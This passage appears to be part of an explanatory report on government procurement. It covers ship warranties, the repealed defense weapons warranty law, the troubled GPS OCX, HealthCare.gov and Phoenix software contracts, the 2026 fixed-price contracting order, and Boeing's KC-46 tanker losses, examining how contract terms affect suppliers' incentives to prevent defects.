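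A guaranty can cost the Navy more than it returns even when the builder pays for repairs. For the destroyer DDG 112, the Navy switched from a fixed-price incentive contract to a firm-fixed-price one during construction, which left the builder responsible for up to $5 million of repairs. The Navy claimed only $459,000 but paid the builder about $902,000, or $443,000 more, mainly for an engineer who sailed with the crew for 12 months. Navy officials said the engineer also scheduled maintenance and upgrades and fixed problems before they became formal claims.

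The Navy's claims on DDG 112 came to 0.08 percent of the ship's construction cost. Commercial ship buyers told GAO that their claims usually total 1 to 2 percent, and at least 1 percent even on well-built ships of a mature design. Navy officials attributed the difference to the builder's experience delivering 34 earlier ships of the type. GAO thought the Navy had less incentive to look for defects because it paid for repairs regardless of fault. That explanation fits LPD 25 better than DDG 112, where the Navy would have paid nothing for further repairs until they reached $5 million.

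How well a warranty works may also depend on who looks for the defects. The Navy's guaranty engineer worked for the builder and didn't identify defects for the Navy. On the Fast Response Cutter, as on commercial ships, the equivalent engineer represented the buyer. One commercial buyer said the ideal person for the job was the most experienced and "crankiest" senior engineer in the fleet.

GAO concluded that the cutter's warranty improved both cost and quality. The evidence on cost is much better than the evidence on quality, which comes largely from interviews with Coast Guard officials, builders and commercial buyers. *Coast Guard Cutters*, a GAO follow-up, reports that the warranty had by then saved the Coast Guard at least $77 million in potential maintenance costs, including about $52 million for replacement engines. But from October 2015 to September 2016 the cutters were fit for missions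 only 42.8 percent of the time, below the minimum target of 48 percent. Coast Guard officials blamed this mainly on unplanned warranty work, which would take each of the first 13 cutters out of the water for about 15 weeks.

The same company made the main engines for the Fast Response Cutters, which had a warranty, and for the larger National Security Cutters, which had a guaranty. Both classes had persistent engine trouble. The ships and their engines differ too much for more than a rough comparison, but the warranty clearly did not prevent the failures. It did save the Coast Guard from paying for them, and it required the builder to keep looking for a design that worked.

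### Do warranties make ships more expensive?

The Navy had no analysis showing that builders would charge more if they had to pay for their defects, but GAO conceded that the officials' reasons for thinking so "could have merit". The Littoral Combat Ships provide some support for the Navy's view, because their builders accepted lower construction costs in exchange for lower limits. But nobody can say whether this saved the Navy money without knowing how much lower the construction costs were and how much the Navy later spent on the builders' defects.

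A warranty can raise the purchase price and still save the agency money. In the claims system example, an agency that pays for repairs can expect to spend $6 million on faults that a $1 million rehearsal would have prevented. If the supplier gives a warranty, it holds the rehearsal and might add the $1 million to its price. The agency then pays more for the system but $5 million less in total. If the supplier had no cheap way to prevent the faults, it would add the full $6 million to its price, plus something for the risk, and the agency would be worse off with the warranty. The Navy's argument is therefore strongest for defects that builders cannot prevent at a reasonable cost.

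GAO replied that several government and private buyers had obtained extensive warranties with little or no increase in price. Navy officials doubted that this would work for the Navy, which often has only one possible builder for a ship. The Navy could have tested both claims by asking for prices with and without a warranty, but it had never done so. It had used its standard guaranty for 50 years, and the latest assessment an official could produce dated from 1980.

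### What the Navy changed

A study the Navy commissioned from the Center for Naval Analyses reached the same conclusions as GAO in December 2016. According to GAO, guidance that the Navy finalized in January 2018 no longer allows shipbuilders to earn profit for correcting defects they are responsible for. The Navy also began requiring builders to record defects and their estimated repair costs until the guaranty ends. In fiscal years 2021 and 2022, it added this requirement to the contracts for three of its newest shipbuilding programs.

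GAO says nobody can measure how much the ban on profit from repairs has saved. The ban doesn't make the builder pay for repairs, so if the Navy reimburses their full cost, the builder neither gains nor loses from a defect.

Congress went further and required a warranty of at least one year on new Navy ships, according to the 2016 US Code as reproduced in Justia's *Warranty requirements for shipbuilding contracts* (2016). The Navy's purchasing rules repeat the requirement in *Criteria for use of warranties*. Both let the contracting officer limit the builder's liability if that is in the government's best interest. Under the full text of the law on congress.wiki, the limit must also be "in keeping with historical levels of warranted work on similar vessels". Those levels were very low. LPD 25's original limit was 0.08 percent of its target price, although the Navy's standard clause suggested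 2 percent of the target construction cost, which would have been over $20 million.

The Navy set a higher minimum guaranty for its new class of frigates. GAO's *Guided Missile Frigate* (2019) reports that builders had to offer at least $5 million per ship, lasting 18 months, for ships expected to cost about $1 billion each. GAO urged the Navy to also ask the competing builders for warranty prices. Navy officials replied that a warranty could raise the price and discourage bidders, but again gave no analysis to support this. They planned to ask the winner for a price before ordering the second ship, when the winner would no longer have competitors. GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented. In November 2025 the Navy canceled all but the first two ships, and the first was about 12 percent complete.

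### When every major weapon needed a warranty

Congress had already tried making warranties compulsory for most major weapons. In the 1970s and 1980s it received many reports of unreliable or defective weapons, and in 1984 it passed a law requiring the Defense Department to obtain written warranties from suppliers. An amended version in the department's authorization act for 1985 applied to weapons that cost more than $100,000 each or more than $10 million in total. The main contractor had to guarantee that the weapon met the contract's design and manufacturing requirements, had no defects in materials or workmanship at delivery, and met its essential performance requirements.

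GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) urged Congress to repeal the law. The auditors reviewed 38 contracts but could find both the warranty price and the value of claims for only eight. On those eight, the government had paid $94 million for warranties and recovered $5 million.

| Weapon | Paid for warranties | Value of claims |
|---|---|---|
| F-15E fighter (two contracts) | $12.0m | $0.4m |
| F-16 fighter (two contracts) | $43.0m | $3.9m |
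| C-17 transport plane (three contracts) | $37.5m | $0.7m |
| Multiple Launch Rocket System (one contract) | $1.6m | $0.1m |
| Total | $94.1m | $5.1m |

Some of these claims were incomplete. One F-16 warranty might eventually have returned $9.9 million instead of the $2.8 million counted, which would raise the total return from about 5 cents on the dollar to 13. An Army review of 36 expired warranties at its Missile Command found that warranties costing $27.9 million had covered $12.5 million of repairs, or 45 cents on the dollar. GAO estimated from the average price in the contracts it reviewed that the military was spending $271 million a year on warranties, not counting the cost of negotiating and administering them.

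However, money recovered is an odd measure of a warranty's success. A warranty that led a supplier to prevent every defect would recover nothing, so low claims are a bad sign only if the failures happened anyway. The Fast Response Cutter's warranty looks successful by this measure partly because the cutters had so many defects.

Many potential warranty claims on weapons were never filed or were not accepted. The F-15E office identified 260 potential claims, and the contractor accepted 134. At the Army's Tank-Automotive and Armaments Command, staff filed 537 of 8,567 potential claims on 21 contracts. An Air Force inspector general's report estimated that mechanics reported only 15 to 20 percent of failures on the forms that many warranties relied on, because the forms were cumbersome. The mechanics' job was to get aircraft flying again, and a warranty claim could mean setting a broken part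 aside until someone decided whether it was covered. They also moved working parts from one aircraft to another, which could void the warranty.

Some warranties required almost nothing of the contractor. In 1991 the F-16 office asked to be excused from buying a performance warranty for an aircraft whose performance it already knew well. It was refused after 11 months, and a second request, for its 1994 purchase, was refused after eight. The warranty it then bought, which GAO called "a warranty in name only", required the planes to complete at least 90 percent of missions reliably and to be available 85 percent of the time. The planes were already achieving 97.2 and 91 percent, so the contractor took no risk.

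Congress had not intended the department to buy warranties like this one, and the law allowed waivers when a warranty wasn't worth its price. But only an assistant secretary or someone more senior could grant a waiver, and for major weapons the department also had to notify Congress. Program officials found it easier to buy a warranty than to seek a waiver. Between 1985 and the 1996 report, only 21 requests reached the assistant secretary level or higher, and 15 succeeded.

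The Defense Department had proposed repeal in 1992 and strongly supported GAO's recommendation. Congress repealed the law in November 1997. Weapons then came under the FAR's ordinary warranty rules, which already covered most other purchases and make warranties optional. In a 2009 guide, the Defense Department told programs to document why a warranty is or isn't appropriate, but in 2016 GAO found no evidence that the Navy had considered one for its ships.

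### When a warranty changes behavior

GAO's 1996 report objected to buying warranties automatically, while its 2016 audit objected to never considering them. Michele Mackin worked on the first and directed the second. Asking how much the supplier expects to pay when its product fails can reconcile the two positions.

Even an overpriced warranty can improve quality, because once the price is agreed, the supplier keeps whatever it doesn't spend on repairs. GAO was therefore only partly right when it argued in 1996 that warranties gave weapons contractors little incentive to improve quality because contractors included the estimated cost of future repairs in the price. The incentive disappears if the supplier expects to pay for few of its failures, regardless of how much the buyer paid for the warranty.

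An agency can buy a full warranty and still give the supplier little extra reason to test its software if few failures lead to accepted claims. Suppose the agency's staff report one failure in five and the supplier accepts half of those claims, roughly the rates in the Air Force and F-15E examples. The supplier then expects to pay for only a tenth of the $6 million in repairs, or $600,000, so it saves money by skipping the $1 million rehearsal. The rehearsal would be worth holding only if the supplier expected to pay for at least a sixth of the repairs.

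Thresholds can have the same effect. Under the 1987 warranty on the Multiple Launch Rocket System, the government paid to repair the first four failures on each launcher, but there was only about one claim per launcher. The Army bought another warranty even though its assessment suggested that the first may even have harmed reliability.

The Fast Response Cutter's warranty avoided these problems. It had no dollar limit, and the Coast Guard recorded each defect, its estimated cost and the date of the repair. The Coast Guard's own engineer pursued the claims. The builder was still producing cutters of the same design, so each correction could prevent claims on later ones. A software supplier with many customers could benefit in the same way, but its buyers would need good records of failures to enforce a warranty. Warranties on the behavior of AI systems would also need an agreed definition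 of failure.

A commercial manufacturer can spread the cost of a warranty over many customers, and competition discourages it from charging much more than it expects to spend on repairs. The Defense Department is usually the only buyer of a weapon, and its supplier often has no direct competition, so the department pays the whole expected cost of the warranty and perhaps a large margin. The department also has little need for the insurance a warranty provides, because the government can absorb losses that would ruin a private buyer.

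Any warranty is limited because the supplier may be unable to absorb those losses. GAO noted that the government has historically rescued major defense firms from large losses, and that the Defense Department gave contractors over $4.3 billion (in 1996 dollars) in extraordinary relief between 1959 and 1993. A supplier that expects to be rescued from large losses has less reason to fear a catastrophic defect than a moderate one.

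The Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter has a warranty designed to solve the problem that GAO found on the Navy's ships. GAO's *Guided Missile Frigate* explains that the Coast Guard used a fixed-price incentive contract for the ship but paid a set amount for the warranty, so the builder must correct all covered defects regardless of cost. Navy officials had doubted that a warranty could work with this type of contract. The cutter program has not yet shown whether it can, because the warranty begins only at delivery. By late 2025 neither of the program's two builders had delivered a ship, and the first had stopped work because of "severe financial strain", gCaptain's *GAO Finds Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter Program Mired in Problems* reports. After a hurricane hit the first builder's shipyard in 2018, the government had authorized up to $659 million in extraordinary relief but did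 not ultimately award that amount, according to WorkBoat's *Coast Guard's OPC program plagued by growing delays and costs*.

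## What happened when governments reimbursed the cost of building software?

Cost-reimbursement contracts rarely carry a warranty, so apart from its reputation, a supplier mainly risks losing its fee. In 2010 the US Air Force used such a contract to replace the software that controls the GPS satellites. The new system, the Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX), was due in 2016. The Defense Department canceled it on April 17, 2026. By then the program had cost about $6.27 billion, and the main part of the system had never taken control of the satellites.

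### A contract signed before the design

GPS receivers work out their position from satellite signals. Crews on the ground use software to operate the satellites and correct the signals. The old software could not control the newest features of satellites already in orbit, including M-code, a military signal that is harder to jam. OCX was supposed to control those features and have much better defenses against cyberattack.

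The program began with some prevention, as the Air Force paid Northrop Grumman and Raytheon about $160 million each from 2007 to build competing prototypes. In February 2010 it awarded Raytheon an $886 million contract to develop the full system. According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX)* (2016), this was a cost-plus contract with no ceiling price, and its award fee depended on the Air Force's judgment of Raytheon's work.

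The Air Force signed the contract before completing a preliminary design review, in which a buyer checks that a design can meet its needs with the time and money available. GAO's *GPS* (2015) explains that officials thought the prototypes had already reduced the risk, and they didn't want to pay two companies to reach the review. The review took place 18 months after the award, when the program had spent over $1 billion. Raytheon was designing the software in eight stages, and officials reviewed only the first two.

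The Air Force's first detailed cost estimate, in November 2012, put development at about $1.6 billion. The Air Force told GAO that it had not formally realized how far the contract was underbid until then. Bidding that low would be reckless under a fixed-price contract, but when the buyer reimburses costs, the company risks only some of its fee, so it can bid low to win without risking much. GAO did not find that Raytheon bid low on purpose, though, and both sides had badly misjudged how much work the cybersecurity rules would require.

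### Postponed work and unscreened code

Raytheon planned to design, write and test each stage of the software before moving on to the next. Developers who work this way can find mistakes early, provided they finish each stage. When Raytheon ran into trouble, it began moving difficult work to later stages. By October 2011, independent reviewers were warning the Defense Department about the growing amount of deferred work and ineffective testing of how the parts fitted together. They expected Block 1, the first full version, to be 15 to 19 months late.

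Cybersecurity caused some of the worst problems. Earlier military programs had routinely obtained waivers from some cybersecurity rules, and Raytheon expected waivers too, but the Air Force granted none. Raytheon officials told GAO that they did not understand how much the rules would require until as late as 2013, three years into the work.

The Air Force said Raytheon had also used open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, without making sure that it met the security rules. The Air Force learned of this only in August 2012, when it audited how Raytheon wrote secure code. Raytheon officials replied that the contract did not specifically address how far they had to scan open-source code. Removing the vulnerabilities took a great deal of rework.

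As with the lost changes in the claims system, the two sides could disagree over whether this was a defect or a missing requirement. Under a fixed-price contract, the answer would have determined who paid for the rework, but under this contract the Air Force reimbursed it either way. The Air Force would also have reimbursed the scans, so Raytheon could not have saved money by skipping them, but it had little financial reason to insist on them.

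The Air Force made the work harder by changing what it wanted. The new GPS satellites seemed likely to be ready before OCX, so in January 2011 the Defense Department told the Air Force to split off the software needed to launch and test them. The contract change for this smaller product, Block 0, came a year later and forced Raytheon to redo its development plan. The Air Force also revised the M-code requirements and the specifications for OCX's links to other government systems. Raytheon officials estimated that by mid-2012 nearly two-thirds of the requirements in place at the August 2011 design review had changed. Raytheon had an interest in a high estimate, but GAO also describes the changes as significant.

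### More defects than Raytheon could fix

In November 2013 the Air Force decided there was too much rework and told Raytheon to stop development and finish more of the engineering for Block 1. In June 2014 it reset the program with a larger budget and a later deadline. The new plan assumed that Raytheon would sharply reduce the number of new defects and resolve them within six months.

Raytheon found defects faster than it could fix them. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors suppliers for the Pentagon, found that most defects were discovered in the later phases of development, when they cost much more to fix. In July 2015, the backlog of unfixed defects was still more than three times what the program had predicted in February.

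Raytheon's programmers were supposed to review each other's work to catch mistakes early, but the agency's audit in November 2014 found that the instructions were often unclear or contradictory and that many reviews did not follow them. Work that had passed review later turned out to contain an abnormally high number of defects. Software built for one computer environment also needed rework before it would run on another. According to Raytheon, the Air Force had asked for several differently configured environments to save on hardware.

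Raytheon assigned roughly 100 to 180 more people to fixing defects than planned, which slowed work on the next iterations, much as in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap.

The estimates below come from GAO and from the Defense Department's reports to Congress. They cover only Raytheon's development contract, not the government's own costs.

| Date of estimate | Expected cost of Raytheon's contract | Block 1 expected |
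|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | $0.9bn | August 2015 |
| November 2012 | $1.6bn | October 2016 |
| June 2014 | $1.7bn | November 2018 |
| December 2014 | Nearly $2.0bn | July 2019 |
| December 2015 | $2.0bn | July 2021 |
| December 2019 | $3.4bn | April 2022 |

In early 2016 the general in charge of military space purchasing called OCX "the No. 1 troubled program within the Department of Defense", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An OCX Insurance Policy*. The Air Force had just given Lockheed Martin $96 million to upgrade the old control system in case Raytheon delivered OCX late. In June the cost of OCX passed a limit set by the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which then requires the department to end the program or certify that it should continue. The department certified OCX and restructured the contract.

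GAO had recommended an independent task force to find out why there were so many defects. GAO later reported that the Air Force never set one up, but the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's own team of software specialists, worked with Raytheon in 2016 and 2017 and got it to automate more of its testing. But GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019) found that Raytheon was still not repairing defects as quickly as its schedule assumed. GAO asked for an independent assessment of the schedule, and the Defense Department refused.

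Some later delays were not Raytheon's fault. After IBM sold the business that made OCX's servers to Lenovo, a foreign-owned company, the government ordered Raytheon to move the system to Hewlett-Packard machines because of the security risk. The pandemic also closed sites and slowed work in classified laboratories, and the government gave Raytheon $13.5 million and more time to compensate, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)*.

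In August 2022 Raytheon started rehearsing the main qualification test on the new machines, and at first only about half of the tests passed. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX)* for that year reports this result but also describes the program as "performing well".

### Acceptance and cancellation

The Space Force, which had taken over the program from the Air Force, accepted OCX in July 2025 with some problems from factory testing still unresolved. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), reports that even after acceptance there was too little data to judge whether the system was effective or could survive a cyberattack. In September, testers began looking for security vulnerabilities.

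The Space Force had a practical reason to accept the system first, because testing OCX with real satellites, antennas and receivers required government equipment and crews. But a buyer with a fixed-price contract would have taken a large risk by accepting software with known faults, because it could have lost its right to free repairs. The Space Force had less to lose, since it was already paying for corrections. In May 2025, before it accepted the system, the government agreed to a $379.8 million contract modification that covered Raytheon's support before and after OCX entered operation, according to EnvZone's *Guiding the Way* (2025). The modification brought the face value of the contract to about $4.5 billion, five times the original price.

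In tests with the rest of the GPS system, testers found problems "across a broad range of capability areas" that could have put existing GPS services at risk, Colonel Stephen Hobbs explained in the Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The Space Force compared the work remaining on OCX with what the old system could already do, and recommended cancellation. The $6.27 billion it had spent by January 2026 includes government testing and program office support, so Raytheon did not receive all of it.

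Raytheon's parent company, RTX, responded that "Raytheon delivered the system in 2025" (Breaking Defense, *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing 'insurmountable' challenges*, 2026). That is correct as a description of the contract, because the government had formally accepted the system before deciding it could not safely use it.

### How much did Raytheon stand to lose?

The Defense Department's reports for 2015 and 2019 give the price of Raytheon's contract but not the fee the company earned. This is a serious omission because the fee was most of what Raytheon had at stake.

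By a rough calculation, that stake may have been small. If the original $886 million included a fee of 10 percent of the expected costs, the fee was about $81 million. By December 2019 Raytheon expected the contract to reach $3.3 billion, an increase of $2.4 billion. If the Air Force had refused to pay any of the original fee, Raytheon would have lost about 3 cents for each dollar of that increase. Some of the increase also paid for new work, such as changes to ground antennas, and a supplier would normally earn more fee on new work.

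Suppliers can still lose millions of dollars in award fees. Defense Daily's *Air Force Withholds $26 Million From Lockheed Martin Over GPS III Delays* reports that Lockheed Martin, which built the GPS III satellites, earned 62 percent of nearly $68 million in available award fees between May 2011 and May 2014. In the last of those years, it earned none of the $17 million available for the first two satellites and could not recover the money later.

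For OCX, the award fee seems to have been badly designed. In July 2015 a Defense Department review board named "a complex incentive structure" as one of five root causes of the program's troubles, along with an unrealistic schedule at the award, Raytheon's failure to use appropriate engineering practices at the start, unclear cybersecurity requirements and high turnover among government staff. The department says the program rewrote the incentives to simplify the criteria, but does not explain what was wrong with them. One guess is that the old criteria rewarded finishing iterations on time, which would have given Raytheon a reason to postpone difficult work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

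By December 2019 the contract also had an incentive fee, according to the Department of Defense's *OCX December 2019 SAR*. Under a typical cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, a supplier's fee falls as its costs rise, until the fee reaches a minimum. This works well for moderate overruns, but once the fee is at its minimum, the supplier loses nothing from a further overrun, so it has no reason to control costs on a program with overruns as large as OCX's.

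Raytheon's reputation did not keep it from winning the next job either. In fiscal year 2021, well after the cost breach, the government gave the company a $234 million contract to extend OCX to the next generation of satellites, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award*. That contract also reimbursed costs and added incentive and award fees. The extension builds on Raytheon's own code, so another company would have had to learn the system first. RTX still held the contract when the Pentagon canceled OCX, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reports.

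### Which problems did the contract cause?

The contract best explains why the rework could go on for so long. A company paying for its own rework would have lost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2014 and would have had to improve its reviews and testing, renegotiate or give up. Raytheon could keep going as long as the Air Force had the money. Reimbursement probably also made the low bid less risky for Raytheon.

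It is harder to show that reimbursement caused the defects. Raytheon could bill the Air Force for careful peer reviews just as it could for repairs, so its poor engineering habits and the Air Force's poor supervision mattered a great deal.

The changes in requirements would have disrupted the work under any contract. Under a fixed-price contract, Raytheon could have asked for more money with each change, and because nearly two-thirds of the requirements changed, most of the original price would have been renegotiated. But officials who must negotiate a price for each change have a reason to ask for fewer of them. Some of the disruption may therefore have come from the cost-reimbursement contract, though it would be difficult to say how much.

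The Air Force's reports to its superiors were a separate failure. In February 2012 the independent reviewers predicted that Block 1 would be 24 months late, but in April the Air Force told the Pentagon's head of purchasing to expect an 11-month delay. In September 2013, about two months before it halted development, it reported a delay of two months. Cost reimbursement makes this optimism easier to maintain, because the supplier has no urgent need to contradict it, but the Air Force had better forecasts and chose not to rely on them. The contract type also does not explain why government staff kept leaving or why the Air Force signed before the design review.

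Other parts of the GPS program, though only a rough comparison, show that suppliers can produce working systems under these terms. Raytheon delivered Block 0, the launch software, under the same contract as the rest of OCX. It was nearly three years late, but it worked, and by the end of 2022 it had supported the launch of five satellites. Lockheed Martin's GPS III program also had an award fee, and despite early delays, the last of its ten satellites reached orbit in April 2026.

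Lockheed Martin kept upgrading the old control system while Raytheon struggled. According to DOT&E, the upgraded system can now operate GPS III satellites and provide the core of the M-code service. Comparing the two suppliers would be unfair, because each upgrade was much smaller than OCX and built on a working system. But the results suggest that project size mattered. Thomas Ainsworth, the official who recommended the cancellation, drew the same lesson when he called for "rapid, incremental" deliveries in place of "all or nothing" systems.

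### HealthCare.gov and the fee that the agency hardly used

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on October 1, 2013, and most people who tried to enroll that day could not. The agency responsible for the site, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had hired CGI Federal in 2011 to build the marketplace at its center. CMS agreed to reimburse CGI's costs and pay a fixed fee before it knew key technical requirements.

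GAO's 2014 audit of the project found that the amount committed to CGI's work grew from $56 million to more than $209 million by February 2014. GAO attributed the increase mainly to changing requirements, made worse by weak oversight. As with OCX, the buyer was partly responsible for the overrun.

CMS had written to CGI about the quality of its work in April 2013, six months before the launch. It could have withheld fees then, but it was afraid to do so when it depended on CGI most, and it concentrated on meeting the launch date instead. It eventually refused to pay about $267,000, equal to 2 percent of the $12.5 million in fees it did pay. This was a trivial penalty for a company that had billed over $200 million.

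CGI did suffer a larger loss, because CMS replaced it. In January 2014 the agency hired Accenture, without competition, to continue the work for $91 million, again reimbursing costs. By June the contract had grown to more than $175 million. Much of that paid for new requirements and improvements, so the total overstates the cost of repairing CGI's mistakes. Still, CMS had again committed to a supplier before it knew what the work would involve.

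### Phoenix and the testing that the buyer cut

In Canada, the buyer itself cut back on prevention. In February 2016, the federal government introduced Phoenix, a payroll system for its roughly 290,000 employees. The purchasing department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, had hired IBM to help design and build it. Phoenix soon paid tens of thousands of people too much, too little or nothing.

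In 2012, IBM told the department that the system would cost $274 million, but the budget approved in 2009 was $155 million, according to the Auditor General of Canada's 2018 report on how the government built Phoenix. The executives in charge worked with IBM to fit the project within that budget instead of asking for more money. They removed or postponed some functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, shortened the schedule and assigned fewer people. They also canceled a trial in a single department and launched the system without testing it as a whole.

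They had avoided asking for another $119 million. In 2017 the Auditor General found over half a billion dollars of outstanding pay errors. The government then expected to spend about $540 million fixing the system, and the Auditor General thought the fix would cost much more.

Phoenix is therefore poor evidence that suppliers neglect prevention because someone else pays for repairs. IBM gave an estimate for a larger project, and the department's executives turned it down. The savings showed up in the budget immediately, while the damage came later and fell on other people, a problem Repenning and Sterman also found in companies. Changing how the department paid IBM would not have solved that problem.

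### The case for reimbursing costs

When neither side knows what a system will cost, there may be no sensible fixed price. Suppose that in 2010 a bidder had thought OCX equally likely to cost $0.9 billion or $3.3 billion. A careful company would have asked for at least the average, $2.1 billion, plus something for the risk of losing $1.2 billion. If the work had then cost $0.9 billion, the Air Force would have overpaid by more than $1 billion. A less careful company would have bid $1 billion and won. If the work had then cost $3.3 billion, the company would have lost $2.3 billion, and the Air Force would have had to rescue it or start again.

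Bajari and Tadelis's argument for cost-plus contracts on complex projects also fits parts of OCX's history. The Air Force could halt development in 2013 and order more engineering without first agreeing on a new price. When the servers became a security risk, the government had Raytheon finish testing on the old machines while building the new ones, and expected this to save $150 million. A fixed-price supplier could have charged heavily for either change, because the government had no other company ready to take over.

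Cost reimbursement also lets the buyer pay for prevention directly, which is why Laffont and Tirole favor it in their theory when quality is important but the buyer can't observe it. The buyer can inspect the records to see whether the supplier ran the tests. On OCX, government monitors could see how many defects were open, when Raytheon had found them and how badly the peer reviews were going. Few buyers of fixed-price software know this much about what they are getting.

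The Air Force had this information and did too little with it. The independent reviewers identified the deferred work and the weak testing in October 2011, when most of the money was still unspent. A buyer that reimburses costs takes on much of the supplier's risk, so it also has to worry about quality itself. To act on what it finds in the supplier's records before a project fails, it needs experienced staff who stay long enough to understand the software, and leaders who are willing to delay a launch or cancel a contract.

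Smaller orders can make cancellation easier. The Space Force now plans to keep the old GPS control system and hire a company to maintain and upgrade it from mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026). It plans to split the work into several task orders, partly to limit the risk to GPS operations. If the first upgrades go badly, it could stop ordering upgrades from that company. But the same company will also maintain the software it upgrades, so unless the contract separates upgrades from maintenance, the Space Force could again pay a supplier to fix the supplier's own mistakes.

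## Does a fixed price make suppliers prevent failures?

Thirteen days after the Defense Department canceled OCX, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use fixed-price contracts wherever they can. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), is based on the argument that suppliers have little reason to control costs when the government reimburses them. It does not mention testing, defects or repairs. Under a fixed price, suppliers pay for rework before delivery but not always for repairs afterwards.

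### What the 2026 order requires

Under the order, a contracting officer who wants to use anything other than a fixed price must justify the choice in writing to the head of the agency. The agency head must also approve the choice for contracts above $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. Each agency head also had 90 days, until July 29, 2026, to review the agency's ten largest contracts without a fixed price and try to renegotiate them.

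The approval rule and the review both exempt emergencies, research and development, and the pre-production development of major systems, so a project like OCX would probably avoid both, although the contracting officer would still have to write a justification. The first HealthCare.gov contract, at $56 million, probably would have needed approval. The order's main evidence is that agencies committed about $120 billion to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. That figure shows these contracts are common, but it doesn't show that fixed prices would have produced better work.

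An interim version of the rule applies to contracts that agencies advertise from July 15, 2026. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) sets out its text and extends it to existing contracts. If an existing contract is above the threshold and has at least 18 months left to run, the agency should justify it by July 15, 2027.

The interim rule closes a loophole by treating fixed-price "level-of-effort" contracts like cost reimbursement and requiring the same approval. Under these contracts, an agency can pay a fixed amount for, say, 10,000 hours of programming, whether or not the programmers finish anything useful, so the supplier takes little responsibility for the result. The law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026) that fixed-price contracts with bonuses do not need approval if the bonuses depend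 only on factors other than cost. An agency could use such a bonus to reward reliability, provided it can measure reliability.

The new paperwork may push officials toward fixed prices even where they are unsuitable. Redstone GCI's *Fixed-Price Contracting Returns as the Default for Federal Contractors* predicts that contracting officers will avoid other types of contract because they would have to prepare more documents, get approval from senior officials and defend the choice to auditors judging it in hindsight. Redstone advises contractors, so it has an interest in warning them, but military program offices have behaved similarly, buying nearly worthless weapons warranties because waivers were harder to get. Redstone also tells suppliers to charge for the extra risk and prepare for a possible "influx of change orders".

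It is too early to judge the order by its results. The White House budget office had issued no memorandum on the ten-contract review as of July 6, according to Redstone GCI. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that the council published a proposed permanent rule on contract types on September 18 and asked for comments by October 19, but set no date for a final version. Earlier administrations adopted similar policies "with mixed results", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For now, the best evidence comes from older fixed-price contracts.

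### Boeing's losses on the KC-46 tanker

In February 2011 the US Air Force hired Boeing to turn its 767 airliner into the KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. On older tankers, an operator looks through a window in the belly of the plane while steering the boom, a rigid tube that delivers the fuel. The KC-46's operator sits near the cockpit and relies on cameras and a three-dimensional display, together called the remote vision system.

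The Air Force used a fixed-price incentive contract because it considered the project fairly low-risk, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022). The aircraft already existed, and most of the military technology seemed mature. Boeing would pay 40 percent of any overrun until the price reached $4.9 billion, and all costs above that. The contract also set fixed or maximum prices for the tankers the Air Force would order later.

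This contract gave Boeing a strong reason to find problems early. Whether total costs were below or above the ceiling, Boeing paid the same share of a test's cost as of the cost of the rework it might prevent, so a test was worthwhile whenever it saved more than it cost.

The vision system failed anyway. In 2017 and 2018 the Air Force identified two critical deficiencies in it and a third in the boom. A critical deficiency is a fault that could kill or injure people or damage aircraft. In changing light, the display's image could wash out or distort the operator's sense of depth, according to The Aviationist's *Air Force And Boeing Launch KC-46 Recovery Plan* (2026). The Air Force restricted some refueling because a boom that scrapes a stealth aircraft can damage the coating that hides it from radar.

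In April 2020 Boeing agreed to redesign the KC-46's whole vision system at no extra cost to the government. Officials once expected the new version in 2023, but according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force expects new KC-46 vision system in 2028* (2026), they now expect it in early 2028, about ten years after the Air Force identified the faults. Installing it across the fleet will take about seven years. The Air Force has blamed some of the recent delay on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification process, which Boeing does not control.

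The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Boeing is still paying for the redesign, including its testing and production. Estimates of Boeing's total losses on the tanker range from over $7 billion (Breaking Defense) to $9.55 billion (Everstine, *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*). These losses come from other design and production problems as well as the vision system.

### Why the losses did not prevent the failure

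A supplier's decision to prevent a failure depends on how likely it thinks the failure is. If the managers in the claims system example put the chance of a $10 million repair at 5 percent instead of 60, they would expect the $1 million rehearsal to save only $500,000 and would skip it, even under a full warranty. Boeing and the Air Force both seem to have underestimated the chance of failures in the tanker program. Making Boeing pay more for a failure could not help much if its managers did not expect the failure.

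Boeing may also have expected to recover its losses later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it bid low on purpose, planning to make up the difference afterwards. The Air Force now plans to buy 75 more tankers from Boeing, without competition and at new prices. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, wants the next contract to be profitable. He said of the current one in January, "This has been a bad contract for the last decade," according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Records $565 Million Loss on KC-46 Tanker Program* (2026).

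Budget documents put the price of a tanker at about $235 million in fiscal year 2027 and $334 million in 2028. If all 75 cost $99 million more, the Air Force will pay an extra $7.4 billion, roughly what Boeing has lost. An Air Force general told senators that Boeing had been selling the current tankers below cost, so some of the increase would only cover the cost of building the new ones, not make up for past losses. The two sides are still negotiating. Even so, a supplier has less to fear from losing money on its current contract if it expects to set a new price later without competition.

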